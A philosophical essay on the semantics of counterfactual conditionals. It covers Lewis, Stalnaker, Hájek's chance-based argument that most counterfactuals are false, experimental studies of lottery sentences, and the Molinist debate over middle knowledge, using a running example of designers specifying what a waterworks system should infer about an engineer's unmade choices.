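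Supervaluation helps only partly. It makes it indeterminate which sphere has the extra property, but still determinate that exactly one does. Goodman accepts all these results and calls it a prejudice to think that a few fundamental properties fix everything else. Todd and colleagues find primitive facts of this kind much harder to accept, partly because nobody could learn them. If there were such a fact about Mara, a complete scan of her brain and a perfect record of her career would not reveal it.

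### "Would" and "might"

Lewis had another reason to reject CEM. He held that "if A, might C" means the same as "it is not the case that if A, would not C". Philosophers call this principle duality. It explains why "she would have approved, but she might have refused" sounds contradictory. It can't be combined with CEM, however, as a short argument shows:

1. If the deputy had rung, Mara might have refused.
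2. By duality, it is not the case that she would have approved.
3. By CEM, she would have refused.

So "might have refused" would entail "would have refused", which is absurd. We have to reject one of the two principles. Lewis kept duality, and Hájek uses the same link between "would" and "might" to argue that most counterfactuals are false.

Mandelkern rejects duality because it conflicts with the probabilities people give to counterfactuals. Mark holds a fair coin and doesn't flip it. Jack says that if Mark had flipped it, it would have landed heads. Sue says that it might have landed tails. Mandelkern reports that most people give Jack's claim a probability of one half and Sue's a probability close to 1. By duality, each claim is the negation of the other, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to about 1.5.

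Some people have told Mandelkern that they can hear Jack's claim as having no chance of being true, especially with the stress on "would". He replies that his argument works as long as one half is a reasonable credence. Zero is the only reasonable answer for a double-tailed coin, and the fair coin seems quite different. Another objection is that people are judging a different sentence, "if Mark had flipped the coin, there would have been a 50% chance of heads". But Mandelkern asked how probable it is that what Jack said is true, and he finds it implausible that people would confuse the two so thoroughly.

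Anyone who gives up duality needs another account of "might". Stalnaker took it to express what the speaker's knowledge leaves open, so that "she might have refused" means roughly "for all I know, she would have refused". Lewis objected that if my pocket is empty but I don't know it, the claim "if I had looked, I might have found a penny" seems false, even though my knowledge doesn't rule a penny out. Hannikainen describes a refinement by Keith DeRose, who adds that the people concerned must have no relevant way to find out otherwise. If looking in the pocket counts as a relevant way, the penny claim is false. DeRose can also explain why "would" and "might not" clash. Asserting that Mara would have approved suggests that you know it, but adding that she might have refused suggests that you don't.

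The credence argument is probably the best reason to think Lewis is wrong about ordinary English, but it also raises a problem for Stalnaker. If "it would have landed heads" is indeterminate, and everyone knows that it is, it isn't clear what it means to have a credence of one half in it. Mandelkern thinks Hawthorne's view fits such credences more easily, since a credence of one half makes sense for a truth we can't discover.

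### Asking people about lottery tickets

Linguists have tested some of these predictions on speakers. *Counterfactuals and Undefinedness* (Marty, Romoli and Santorio 2020) compares three theories. On Lewis's universal theory, a counterfactual is false unless its consequent holds at all the closest worlds. The selection theory combines Stalnaker's account with supervaluation. On the homogeneity theory, the truth of a counterfactual also depends on all the closest worlds, but it has no truth value if its consequent holds at only some of them.

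The important cases involved a mixed lottery, where some of the tickets people buy win and others lose. Participants gave intermediate ratings to the claim that ticket 37 would win if someone bought it. They rated the claim that none of the tickets would win if bought as low as plainly false sentences. The second result counts against Lewis's view, on which it is false of each ticket that it would win if bought, and therefore true that none of them would.

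Defenders of homogeneity had a possible reply. When a sentence lacks a truth value, people may treat it as true or false depending on what matters to them at the time. In *Counterfactuals (not) under discussion*, Ramotowska, Marty and colleagues therefore varied what mattered. They recruited 100 native English speakers and told each of them about an investor. One investor wanted at least a shot at winning, and the other wanted to win every single time. Participants read about a lottery, decided whether the investor would enter, and then used a slider from "Completely false" to "Completely true" to rate a counterfactual about tickets that nobody had bought. The theories make these predictions for the mixed lottery:

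| If someone had bought them... | Universal | Selection | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ticket would have won | False | False | Depends on the investor's goal |
| Some tickets would have won | False | True | Depends on the investor's goal |
| No ticket would have won | True | False | Depends on the investor's goal |
| Not every ticket would have won | True | True | Depends on the investor's goal |

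Participants clearly understood the investors' goals. In the mixed lottery, 90% said that the investor who wanted a shot at winning would enter, compared with 17% for the one who wanted to win every time. But the goals had no significant effect on the truth ratings. The ratings depended instead on whether the sentence used a strong word ("every" or "none") or a weak one ("some" or "not every"), with an estimated effect of about 77 points on the slider (β = −77.12, p < .001). This is the pattern in the selection column. The slides for the talk report the same result, with a final sample of 87. The published paper, *Counterfactuals and quantificational force* (2025), reports two experiments and also favours the selection theory.

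These results count against Lewis's account of what English speakers mean, but they don't show whether Stalnaker or Hawthorne is right. If one counterfactual about each ticket is true but unknowable, people should still accept that some tickets would have won and reject the claim that none would. An intermediate rating for ticket 37 could reflect either indeterminacy or moderate confidence that the ticket would have won.

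The selection theory also needs an extra assumption to make "none would have won" false on every precisification. Each ticket has its own antecedent, so a selection function could in principle pick, for every ticket, a world where that ticket loses. We have to exclude such functions, which seems reasonable in a lottery with several winners.

Todd and colleagues would have a more general reservation, since they expect readers of a short story about an ordinary situation to suppose that some unmentioned fact settles the outcome. Participants might have assumed, for instance, that certain tickets were going to win whether or not anyone bought them. Their responses would then fit CEM without showing that there is an answer when nothing settles the outcome.

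### Acting on a false target or an indeterminate one

Suppose the designers of the waterworks system are training it to answer questions about Mara. They need to label the correct answers to two questions, whether she would have approved if the deputy had rung and whether she would have refused. If the two worlds tie and Lewis is right, both labels should be "no". If Stalnaker is right, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct for either question, and the designers should leave both blank. On Hawthorne's view, one label should be "yes" and the other "no", but nobody can tell which question should get the "yes".

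Answering "no" to both questions could be dangerous even if Lewis is right. An operator who asks whether Mara would have approved, and is told "no", will probably conclude that she would have refused and leave the water running. The system would have to add that she wouldn't have refused either, and explain how both answers could be correct.

The views also differ over what the system may do. Suppose the tie extends to Mara's own choice at the desk, so that she shuts off the water in one of the closest worlds and leaves it on in the other. She warns the hospital in both and adds poison in neither. On all three views she would have warned the hospital, so the system should warn it. But on Lewis's view it is false that she would have shut off the water, false that she would have left it on, and false that she would have added poison, so all three acts fail an instruction to do what she would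 have done. On Stalnaker's view, adding poison fails on every precisification, while shutting off the water and leaving it on each succeed on some. The instruction then rules out adding poison but doesn't settle whether to shut off the water.

A designer who agrees with Lewis can get the same result by telling the system to do only what Mara *might* have done. Here "might" must have Lewis's meaning, on which Mara might have done something only if she does it in at least one of the closest worlds. If it means "for all the system knows" instead, the instruction permits more when the system knows less, and a system that knew almost nothing about Mara could count nearly anything as something she might have done.

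## The claim that most counterfactuals are false

An instruction to do only what Mara *might* have done rules out poison only if there was no chance that she would add it. Suppose there was a one-in-a-billion chance that she would have lost her mind that night and poisoned the supply. Then it seems that she might have done it, and if she might have, it seems false that she would not have. Hájek accepts this reasoning, applies it to almost all counterfactuals, and argues that most of those anyone has ever spoken or written are false.

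### From chance to falsehood

His main argument has three premises:

1. Most ordinary counterfactuals concern outcomes that would have been a matter of chance.
2. If C would have had some chance of failing had A been the case, then C might have failed had A been the case.
3. If C might have failed had A been the case, then "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is false.

It follows that most ordinary counterfactuals are false.

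The first premise comes from physics. According to quantum mechanics, a billiard ball has a minute chance of passing straight through the ball it hits, and a person who jumps has a minute chance of not coming down. So "if I jumped, I would come down" is about a chancy outcome, though nobody would normally think of it that way. Ordinary possibilities are often enough to make an outcome chancy. If you let go of a cup, a gust of wind might lift it or somebody might catch it. If the deputy had rung Mara, she might have misheard him.

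Kocurek points out in *Does Chance Undermine Would?* that most critics don't challenge the other two premises. The third is weaker than the duality of "would" and "might", because it requires only that the two claims can't both be true. To support it, Hájek relies partly on the clash between "would" and "might not" discussed earlier. He also notes that people naturally disagree with a claim about what would happen by pointing out what might happen instead.

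DeRose explains the clash by what speakers represent themselves as knowing. Hájek replies that this leads to a stranger kind of scepticism. Whenever the "might not" claim is true, nobody could know the "would" claim or properly assert it. Most ordinary counterfactuals would then be unassertable even if they were true. He thinks most of them are false but assertable, since people assert them all the time without doing anything wrong.

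### Why a high chance is not enough

Hájek uses a coin to test the reply that a very small chance of failure doesn't matter, and that C would have happened as long as its chance would have been high enough. The coin has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads. Nobody ever tosses it, but suppose someone had tossed it 100 million times.

By the proposed rule, the first toss would have landed heads, because its chance of heads is so high. The second would have landed heads for the same reason, and so on to the last. We can now join these results with a principle called agglomeration:

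$$A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C_1,\quad A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C_2 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} (C_1 \wedge C_2).$$

If one thing would have happened and another would have happened, all under the same supposition, then both would have happened. Repeating this step gives the result that all 100 million tosses would have landed heads. But the chance of that is

$$0.999999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-44},$$

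and we should expect about 100 tails. The chance of at least one tail is far higher than 0.999999, so by the very same rule the coin would *not* have landed heads every time. The rule has led to a contradiction.

Mara is less reliable than this coin, so the problem arises sooner. Suppose a manager who wanted to save money had sent her 100 similar requests to skip a safety test, and she had an independent 0.97 chance of refusing each one. The chance that she refuses all of them is $0.97^{100}$, or about 0.048. If a chance above 0.95 is enough for "would", then she would have refused each request, and by agglomeration she would have refused all 100. But the chance that she grants at least one is about 0.952, also above 0.95, so she would have granted at least one. We could raise the threshold, but a longer series of requests, or a series put to a more reliable engineer, would cause the same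 problem.

Agglomeration requires the counterfactuals to share one antecedent, which here is that all 100 requests arrive. It doesn't apply to 100 separate suppositions, each about one request arriving alone. This makes the mistake easy to miss in practice. A system that answers questions about Mara one at a time could answer "she would have refused" each time and seem sensible, until somebody used its answers to conclude that she never gave in.

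Hájek has another objection to ignoring small chances. An outcome's chance depends on how finely we describe it. There might be a thousand equally likely ways for Mara to word a refusal, each with a chance of 0.00097, much lower than the 0.03 chance that she grants the request. If a 0.03 chance is small enough to ignore, then so is the chance of each particular refusal, and we would have to conclude that she would not have refused in any of these ways.

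Giving up agglomeration would avoid the contradiction, but the principle is hard to fault. Stalnaker and David Lewis accept it for any finite number of consequents. Hájek describes it as ordinary "and" reasoning under a supposition, and attributes the contradiction to the rule about high chances instead.

### Unspecific antecedents

All this assumes that the world is chancy. Hájek has a second argument that works even if it isn't. It relies on unspecific antecedents, which can come true in many ways, with different consequences.

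He imagines a glass so thin that almost any knock would break it, except for one small tough spot on the base. He says it is false that the glass would break if someone struck it, because someone might strike the tough spot. The exact place and force of the blow determine whether the glass breaks, so no chance is involved, but "if someone struck it" doesn't specify the place.

"If the deputy had rung Mara" is unspecific in the same way, since it doesn't fix when he rings or how frightened he sounds. Suppose Mara's brain is deterministic and 97 out of every 100 of these calls lead to a refusal. Then she might have refused and she might have approved, depending on the call, so by premise 3 neither "she would have refused" nor "she would have approved" is true.

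Edgington makes this point with her remark about tossing a coin. In the passage Hájek quotes, she allows that our world may be deterministic but denies that it is "crudely" so, because ordinary antecedents rarely include enough detail for deterministic laws to determine what would happen. Some philosophers go further and say that this lack of detail produces genuine chances even in a deterministic world, in which case the first argument applies as well.

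To show how demanding an unspecific antecedent is, Hájek asks about the sentence "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". Nearly everyone he has asked agrees that it is false. It makes no difference if Rome is much easier to reach. The result doesn't depend on the word "or" either. Most people he has asked also deny that we would be in Italy if we were in a great ancient city whose river has a name starting with "Ti", a description that fits both Rome, on the Tiber, and Baghdad, on the Tigris. In his draft he concludes that a single bad case among many good ones "poisons" the whole counterfactual.

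A well-known counterexample to this idea is "If Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies, it would have joined the Axis." This sounds true, even though it is plainly false that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Hájek answers that a counterfactual presupposes that its antecedent was a live possibility. Anyone who accepts the sentence about Spain has ruled out its joining the Allies, so that case no longer counts. This restriction seems fair, and it helps a little with Mara because we can ignore calls that the deputy had no chance of making. But a slightly more frightened call was surely possible.

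If determinism is true, a designer could try to make the antecedent specific enough to settle Mara's answer. Hájek doubts that this would help much, because such antecedents are too complicated for anyone to state. We could weaken the consequent instead, but "if the deputy had rung, Mara would have said something" is too vague to help anyone run a waterworks.

### Against the closest worlds

A follower of Stalnaker or David Lewis might object that the strange cases occur only in worlds far from the actual one. In the closest worlds where I jump, they would say, I come down, so the counterfactual is true. Hájek's 2025 paper largely argues against this way of thinking.

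He regards a typical counterfactual as a prediction from a hypothetical starting point. We go back to a moment when the antecedent could have come true, suppose that it did, and say what would have happened next. We don't think a prediction about tomorrow is true only if tomorrow resembles today as much as possible, and he sees no reason why resemblance should matter more when the starting point is hypothetical.

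Judging counterfactuals by similarity also gives odd results. Suppose you arrive one minute early after a long journey. The world most like ours in which you got lost is presumably one where you got lost very briefly, so this test implies that if you had got lost, you would still have arrived on time. But perhaps the only easy mistake on the route was to miss a turning, which would have delayed you by an hour. Then the most similar world in which you got lost doesn't show the most likely way of getting lost, which seems to matter more.

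David Lewis replaced ordinary similarity with a ranking that gives great weight to a large region of perfect match with actual history. As we saw, this might favour a later telephone call over an earlier one. Hájek gives an extreme example. He didn't click his fingers at any time last year. The ranking implies that if he had, he would have done it at the last possible moment, midnight on New Year's Eve, because that gives the longest match with actual history. The same is true of everyone else who didn't click their fingers, so if they had all done so, billions of people would have clicked at the same instant.

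Radioactive decay gives a precise example of the conflict between David Lewis's ranking and probability. If a tritium atom had decayed last year, it would have been most likely to do so early in the year, since each second is less likely than the one before to be when the atom decays. Under Lewis's ranking, it would have decayed in the final second, which is the least likely one.

Lewis later tried to deal with chancy worlds by saying that remarkable coincidences, which he called quasi-miracles, make a world less similar to ours. Hájek objects that this builds the gambler's fallacy into counterfactuals. Suppose 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle but 19 would not. Then, on Lewis's account, if a fair coin had landed heads 19 times in a row, it would have landed tails next, even though the tosses are independent.

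Hájek thinks that no better ordering would help, because any account that considers only the worlds at the front of an ordering will ignore some that had a real chance of coming about, whatever it orders them by. One could reply that the ordering should put every world with a positive chance at the front. He would be happy with that, because chance alone would then determine which worlds the account considers.

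### Chance in place of closeness

His own proposal therefore uses chance directly. For a counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent C, it uses the conditional chance of C given A, at a "fork time" $t$ when things could still have gone either way:

$$A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C \text{ is true} \iff ch_t(C \mid A) = 1.$$

The fork should come shortly before the time of the antecedent, but early enough for the antecedent to come about without a sudden jolt. Nixon should have time to walk over to the button instead of lunging at it. For the night call, a suitable time might be when the deputy was still wondering whether to ring. The conditional chance then weights each call he could have made by how likely he was to make it, so nobody has to decide which call is closest.

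Hájek points out that this account preserves agglomeration. If two things each have a conditional chance of 1 given A, so does their conjunction. It also blocks the inference from "if I struck the match, it would light" to the same claim about a soaked match, because the two antecedents can have different fork times. (In his draft he argues that even a chance of 1 isn't quite enough, since a coin tossed for ever might never land heads although the chance of that is 0. The 2025 paper leaves this to a footnote on technical repairs.)

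The account also has a graded version, in which "If A were the case, it is $p$ probable that C would be the case" is true when $ch_t(C \mid A) = p$. Plain "would" is the special case where $p$ is 1.

Because the standard is so high, "if I had released the cup, it would have fallen" counts as false. Hájek explains why people think otherwise by comparing it with "France is hexagonal", which is false but close enough to the truth for most purposes. The conditional chance that the cup would fall was almost 1, so the counterfactual is approximately true. It may likewise be approximately true that Mara would not have added poison. But if the chance that she would shut off the water was one half, neither claim about the valves is approximately true.

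Stalnaker and David Lewis agree that if the deputy rings and Mara approves, then "if he rang, she would approve" was true. On the chance account, it was false if she had any chance of refusing, even though she approved. Hájek says in his draft that he could live with conceding cases where the antecedent comes true, since people seldom use counterfactuals for things they know happened. But these cases matter to anyone who wants to test a claim about what Mara would do by asking her. On the chance account, her answer can show that a "would" claim was false, or at least that its chance was below 1, but no single answer can show that one was true.

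Kocurek has found a problem with the original premises that the chance account may avoid. It concerns whether the statement "Mara refuses, and there is some chance that she doesn't" is consistent.

Suppose the statement "she refuses, and there is some chance of her not refusing" is consistent. Then we can use it as an antecedent: if it were true, she would refuse, and there would be some chance of her not refusing. By premise 2 she might not refuse, and by premise 3 it is false that she would refuse. So a consistent supposition has led to a contradiction. Now suppose the statement is inconsistent, so that her refusing implies that there is no chance of her not refusing. If she would have some chance of refusing, then she might refuse, and so there might be no chance of her not refusing. That conflicts with saying that she would also have some chance of not refusing. We could then no longer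 say that a coin, if tossed, would have some chance of heads and some chance of tails, which is the kind of claim Hájek wants to keep.

The conditional version seems to avoid the problem because it uses the chance of refusal *given the whole antecedent*. If the antecedent already includes her refusal, that chance is 1, and premise 2 no longer implies that she might not refuse. Kocurek instead thinks that most counterfactuals are unsettled, as many claims about the future are, and that being unsettled doesn't make them false.

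### Leaving remote possibilities out of the conversation

Several philosophers try to keep ordinary counterfactuals true by appealing to context. Kocurek lists Karen Lewis (not David Lewis) among them. On this kind of view, whether a counterfactual is true depends on which possibilities matter in the conversation. When people are talking about cups and floors, quantum tunnelling doesn't matter, so "if you dropped it, it would fall" is true. Once a physicist brings up tunnelling, the same words express something false.

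Hájek thinks that counterfactuals work differently from a remark at a party that all the beer is in the fridge. The speaker obviously means the beer for the party. If the conversation later turns to all the beer in the world, the speaker can still insist that the remark was true and say which beer it was about. But someone who says "if I jumped, I would come down" and then learns about tunnelling feels some pressure to take it back, and can't easily list all the possibilities that the remark was meant to exclude. The chance of tunnelling also existed before anyone mentioned it. Similarly, if a friend was standing by to catch you, it was false that you would have hit the floor, whether or not you had noticed the friend.

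That last example is less decisive than it looks, because a friend being ready to catch you is an ordinary possibility, and a defender of context could say it was relevant all along. The comparison with beer is better. Still, when someone mentions tunnelling, people sometimes reply "you know what I meant", which is what we would expect if context played some role.

The context view has a more practical difficulty in Mara's case. People can easily agree to ignore tunnelling, but a water company should consider a 0.03 chance that she would skip a safety test. If one operator ignores that chance and another doesn't, the sentence "she would have refused" could be true when the first says it and false when the second does. The designers would have to decide which possibilities count before the system could use such a sentence as an instruction.

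### Counting a high chance as truth

Hannes Leitgeb agrees with Hájek that counterfactuals depend on conditional chances, but he sets a lower standard. He holds that "if A, would C" is true when $ch(C \mid A)$ is very high, and that what counts as very high depends on the context. On this view, most everyday counterfactuals are true.

A threshold view faces the difficulty raised by the coin example. With any fixed threshold below 1, we can have 100 true claims about what Mara would refuse and a false claim that she would refuse all 100. The view therefore has to restrict agglomeration, the inference from the separate claims to their conjunction. Whether that is a serious problem depends on what we want counterfactuals for. We already know not to add up 100 rounded numbers and trust the last digit of the total, and perhaps we should treat "would" claims with the same care. But it is strange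 to accept, under a single supposition, that Mara would have refused each request and then deny that she would have refused them all.

In the 2025 paper, Hájek doesn't insist on his stricter version. He considers his disagreement with Leitgeb minor compared with their shared disagreement with similarity accounts.

### True but uncertain

A more direct reply is that chances do not make counterfactuals false. John Hawthorne and H. O. Stefánsson have given versions of it, and Boylan defends it in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*.

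Boylan starts with a sentence about the future: "The plate will smash, but there is a small chance it will quantum tunnel." It sounds as bad as Hájek's examples, but it can't be a contradiction, because an event with a chance below 1 can still happen. The better explanation is that mentioning the small chance makes us unwilling to say we *know* the plate will smash. He thinks the same is true of counterfactuals: a chance of a different outcome conflicts with claiming to know the counterfactual, at least by strict standards, but not with its being true.

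He explains how a chancy counterfactual could be true by borrowing Stalnaker's single selected world but having it picked at random instead of by similarity. "If the deputy had rung, she would have refused" is true if she refuses in the selected world. When the chance of refusal is 0.97, we should be 97% confident in the counterfactual. We should be only about 4.8% confident that she would have refused all 100 of the requests. She would probably have granted a few, though we can't say which.

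If a small chance of a different outcome doesn't make a counterfactual false, it is hard to see why a large chance would. Boylan accepts that it doesn't. On this view, it could be true that all 100 million tosses of Hájek's coin would have landed heads, just as 100 million actual tosses could all land heads, although nobody should expect either. Hájek replies that people can film the result of an actual toss, but only some further fact could settle a hypothetical one, and he finds such facts mysterious.

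Boylan also argues that scepticism about counterfactuals spreads to ordinary knowledge of the future. Suppose the deputy knows that Mara will arrive at work by six, but doesn't know whether she will drive or take the bus.

1. Since he knows she will arrive by six, he knows that either she won't take the bus or she will arrive by six.
2. For all he knows, she will take the bus. So he knows that *if* she takes the bus, she will arrive by six.
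3. The bus has some chance of breaking down. If any chance of failure makes a conditional false, the one in step 2 is false, and he can't know it.

So he didn't know after all that she would arrive by six, and the same reasoning applies to almost everything else we think we know about the future.

The argument depends on treating "if she takes the bus, she will" like "if she took the bus, she would". But one can be true when the other is false. Suppose we know that either the butler or the gardener is going to try to kill the Count, but not which. Then we know that if the butler doesn't try, the gardener will. If it turns out to be the butler, it is false that the gardener would have tried if the butler hadn't. Boylan grants this, but points out that our evidence in such cases merely eliminates suspects. With buses and plates, one event depends on the other, and the "will" and "would" sentences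 seem to be either both true or both false. It sounds contradictory to say, "I don't know whether the plate will smash if I drop it, but it's false that it would smash if I dropped it."

This is a problem for Hájek, though it may not refute his view. Someone who accepts that "I would come down" is false but close enough to the truth might say the same about "the deputy knows she will arrive by six". Boylan thinks giving up so much knowledge is much worse than giving up some counterfactuals, and many people will agree with him.

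Edgington keeps the probabilities without the hidden facts. She thinks that most counterfactuals are neither true nor false, and that the right value for one is the chance of its consequent given its antecedent, just before the antecedent turned out to be false. Hájek asks what the probability of a counterfactual could be if it isn't the probability that it is true. He also notes that some counterfactuals are obviously true, such as those whose antecedents entail their consequents. This dispute makes little difference to the designers of the waterworks system, because neither view gives them a true answer to copy when Mara could have decided either way.

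### "She would very probably refuse"

Hájek concedes that some everyday counterfactuals about probability are true, such as "if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, very probably nobody else would have". He can accept "if asked, Mara would very probably refuse" on the same grounds, and so can his opponents. The table shows how each view applies to the 100 requests, with 0.95 as the threshold for the high-chance view.

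| View | "She would refuse request 17" | "She would refuse all 100" | "She would very probably refuse request 17" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional chance of 1 (Hájek) | False | False | True |
| High conditional chance (Leitgeb) | True | False | True |
| Random selection (Boylan) | 97% likely to be true | About 4.8% likely to be true | True |
| Context (Karen Lewis) | True if the conversation ignores her lapses | The same, but harder to ignore them | True |

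The agreement in the last column depends on what "very probably" means. It could mean that in every relevant version of the request, she would have a high chance of refusing. If she is a deterministic machine that refuses 97 versions out of 100, that claim is false, because in the other three her chance of refusing is 0. Everyone can accept the claim that, before anyone asks, the chance that she refuses given that someone asks is 0.97. This claim is about actual chances, so it doesn't require a theory of which merely possible request is the relevant one.

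It does require such chances to exist. Hájek suggests that free acts may have none, because people can make the frequency of their own free acts whatever they like. Mara could decide tomorrow to start granting every request. If he is right, "very probably" has to express somebody's credence, based on her record and what else we know about her.

A designer who wants to rule out poison can replace "do only what Mara might have done" with a threshold, such as "do nothing that she had less than a 1% chance of doing". The threshold has to apply to broad descriptions like "adds poison" and "shuts off the water". Any act becomes unlikely if we describe it in enough detail, so a threshold applied to exact movements of the valve might rule out everything the system could do.

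## What could make claims about unmade choices true

A threshold on chances can rule out poison, but it doesn't give a true answer about what Mara would have done with the valves. If there is a true answer, presumably something makes it true. Stalnaker thought that neither claim about the untossed coin is true unless some fact makes it so, and he left open what that fact might be. Catholic theologians were already arguing about the same question in the 1580s, but about human choices rather than coins. Adams (1977) reopened their argument in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* by asking whether President Kennedy would have bombed North Vietnam if he had lived, and whether even God knows.

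### Middle knowledge and the siege of Keilah

The dispute between Jesuits and Dominicans was about how God can control history if people act freely. In both that dispute and the modern debate, an act counts as free only if neither logic nor prior causes determine it. The Dominicans seem to have held that God causes people's actions. The Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God instead arranges people's circumstances, knowing what each person would freely do in them.

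Molina called this "middle knowledge", because it falls between God's knowledge of necessary truths and knowledge of what depends on God's will. God would know in this way what each person would freely do in circumstances that may never arise. Philosophers now call claims of this kind counterfactuals of freedom. Adams (1991) remarks in *An Anti-Molinist Argument* that anyone who knew all of them could probably become emperor of the world without being omnipotent.

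The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story in the first book of Samuel. David has rescued the city of Keilah from the Philistines and is staying there when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege it and capture him. Through an ephod, apparently a device for getting yes-or-no answers, he asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will hand him over. God answers yes to both. So David leaves, Saul has no reason to besiege the city, and the men of Keilah never get the chance to betray him.

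As plain predictions, both answers would have been false, since neither event happened. The Jesuits therefore took God to be confirming two conditionals:

1. If David stayed in Keilah, Saul would besiege the city.
2. If David stayed and Saul besieged the city, the men of Keilah would surrender him.

Nobody can know something that isn't true, so the doctrine requires these conditionals to be true. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, saw that the whole controversy depended on whether they have "a knowable determinate truth". He argued that either the first conditional or its opposite, that Saul would *not* besiege the city, had to be true. This principle is called conditional excluded middle. His Dominican opponent Diego Alvarez rejected it much as David Lewis later did, arguing that denying a conditional means denying the whole of it and not just its second half.

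The waterworks designers want to get a yes or no answer from Mara's logs about a choice that nobody is going to make, like the answer David got from the ephod.

### The grounding objection

Adams doubts that either conditional about Keilah was ever true, because he can't find anything that would make it true. He considers the candidates in turn:

1. *The event itself.* A prediction can be true because the predicted event happens. But Saul never besieged Keilah.
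2. *Logic.* "David stays in Keilah" doesn't logically imply "Saul besieges Keilah".
3. *Causes.* David's staying, together with the rest of the situation, might have caused Saul to attack. But then Saul would not have acted freely in the required sense.
4. *Intentions and character.* Saul did apparently intend to attack, and perhaps the leading men of Keilah were cowardly and ungrateful. But a free person can act out of character, have a change of mind, or fail to carry out an intention.

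So intentions and character support only the claim that Saul would *probably* besiege the city. David could prudently leave on that basis, but middle knowledge requires more, because God is supposed to know infallibly what people would do. Philosophers call this argument the grounding objection. In 1991 Adams went further and said such counterfactuals are false, at least when the person never performs the action.

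Suárez had anticipated the retreat to "probably". He argued that if Saul would probably besiege the city, then it is probably true that Saul would besiege it, and nobody can say that while denying that it could be true. Adams replies that "probably" applies instead to the plain prediction "Saul will besiege Keilah". If David had stayed, Saul would *definitely* have had intentions and a character that made this prediction probable. On this reading, "Mara would probably have shut off the water" describes tendencies that she would definitely have had when the telephone rang.

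Molina's own explanation was that God understands people so deeply that God knows for certain what is in itself uncertain. Suárez rejected this because fully comprehending something already means understanding everything there is to understand about it. Similarly, more data and computing power can help a machine that predicts people find an answer that exists, but they can't create one.

Suárez suggested instead that, for each situation, every possible person has either the property of being someone who would do a given act or the property of being someone who would refrain. On his view, nothing else about the person, and nothing outside the person, explains which property they have. Adams says he has no idea what such a property would be, but admits that it is hard to refute someone who claims to understand it.

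### Plantinga's replies

Alvin Plantinga revived middle knowledge in the 1970s and at first defended it with the closest-worlds account. On that account, what Saul would have done if David had stayed is what Saul does in the closest worlds where David stays.

Adams thinks this restates the problem without solving it. As in the Nixon example, the closest world by ordinary similarity may well be one where Saul acts out of character and the later history of Israel goes on much as it did. We could give more weight to Saul's character, but letting it settle the matter would contradict our firm belief that people might act out of character even when they probably wouldn't. Pruss (2002) says in *The Subjunctive Conditional Law of Excluded Middle* that Plantinga allows the counterfactuals themselves to count towards closeness. If it is true that a man would take a bribe, then worlds where he takes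 it are closer to ours for that reason, so closeness can't also be what makes the counterfactual true.

Plantinga later answered the grounding objection more directly, in a passage quoted in *Ontological Determination and the Grounding Objection to Counterfactuals of Freedom* (Guleserian, 2008). He doubts that every truth needs something to make it true, but if every truth does, he thinks claims about unmade choices have something that makes them true. If you freely did something yesterday, perhaps what makes it true that you did it is just that you did. Plantinga thinks we can say the same sort of thing about Curley, a fictional mayor. If Curley would have taken a $35,000 bribe, what makes this true is just that he is *such that* he would have taken it.

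The doubt about truth-makers is reasonable in some cases. For example, it would be odd to look for something that makes it true that there are no unicorns. But yesterday's act and Curley's unmade choice are less alike than Plantinga suggests. The act happened at a particular time and place, and somebody could have seen it. If Mara had done it, it would be in the logs. Curley could be "such that" he would take the bribe without this showing up anywhere.

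Guleserian argues that accepting such facts would also defeat their purpose. If it is a fact about Curley that he would take the bribe, then this fact and the offer together guarantee that he takes it, so he doesn't take it freely. Adams reaches a similar conclusion by adapting an argument of William Hasker's about what explains what:

1. In Molina's view, God relies on truths about what we would do when deciding whether to create us. So these truths help to explain God's decision.
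2. God's decision helps to explain our existence, and our existence helps to explain our choices.
3. So the truths about what we would do come before our choices in the order of explanation.
4. If I do something freely, nothing that comes before my choice in that order can rule out my doing otherwise.
5. But the truth that I would do it in these circumstances does rule that out. So I don't do it freely.

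Adams expects Molina's followers to attack step 4, which he considers the most debatable. *Truth and Molinism* criticises a different point in Hasker's original argument, his claim that if a counterfactual about you would have been true even if you had never been in the situation, you don't make it true by acting as you do. The paper says he asserts this without arguing for it. The charge that middle knowledge would leave nobody free is still current, and Climenhaga and Rubio defend a version of it in *Molinism*.

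None of this needs to worry the waterworks designers. A theologian has to explain how Mara can be free if there are facts about what she would do, but the designers only need there to be such facts. Even if those facts meant that her choices were not free in Molina's sense, the system would still have a correct answer to aim for.

### Curley's larger bribe

In Plantinga's best-known example, from 1974, Curley accepts a $35,000 bribe to drop his opposition to a freeway. Plantinga thinks Curley clearly would still have accepted if the bribe had been $36,000, and Adams agrees. So at least one claim about a free choice in circumstances that never arose seems to be true.

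Adams explains this by pointing out that Curley did take a bribe, and that an extra $1,000 would not have made him less likely to take it. Saul never besieged Keilah, so no similar act supports the claim about him. Adams adds that the claim about $36,000 becomes true only once Curley has accepted the $35,000, which is too late to help God decide whether to create Curley. The designers don't have this problem, because Mara has already made every decision in her logs.

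*A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* proposes a general principle behind the Curley case that also covers some other choices. If someone freely chose an option, the principle implies that they would also have chosen it in different circumstances, as long as they had the same options, every consideration in its favour was at least as strong, and no consideration against it was stronger. These conditions depend on how things look to the person choosing. So Curley might have refused $36,000 if the law punished bribes above $35,000 more severely, if he could launder only the smaller sum, or if he especially liked numbers divisible by seven.

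The paper's main argument for the principle is about acting for reasons. If Curley took the bribe *because of* the money, it seems he would also have taken a larger one. Some philosophers who think free choices are undetermined reject this. Suppose we erased a woman's memory of a free choice and put her back in exactly the same circumstances. She might choose differently the second time, so it seems she might also have chosen differently if the original circumstances had been slightly different.

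The paper accepts that she might choose differently the second time, but denies that this shows how she would have chosen if the first occasion had been different. If any change at all could have altered a free choice, we could never say, "You would have been stranded if I hadn't filled up your car," because with an empty tank you might not have made the trip. This argument is persuasive for changes that had no bearing on the choice, but it is less clear why an undetermined choice should stay the same when the reasons change, even if they only get stronger. The paper also offers a weaker principle, that the person would *probably* have made the same choice, which is easier to accept.

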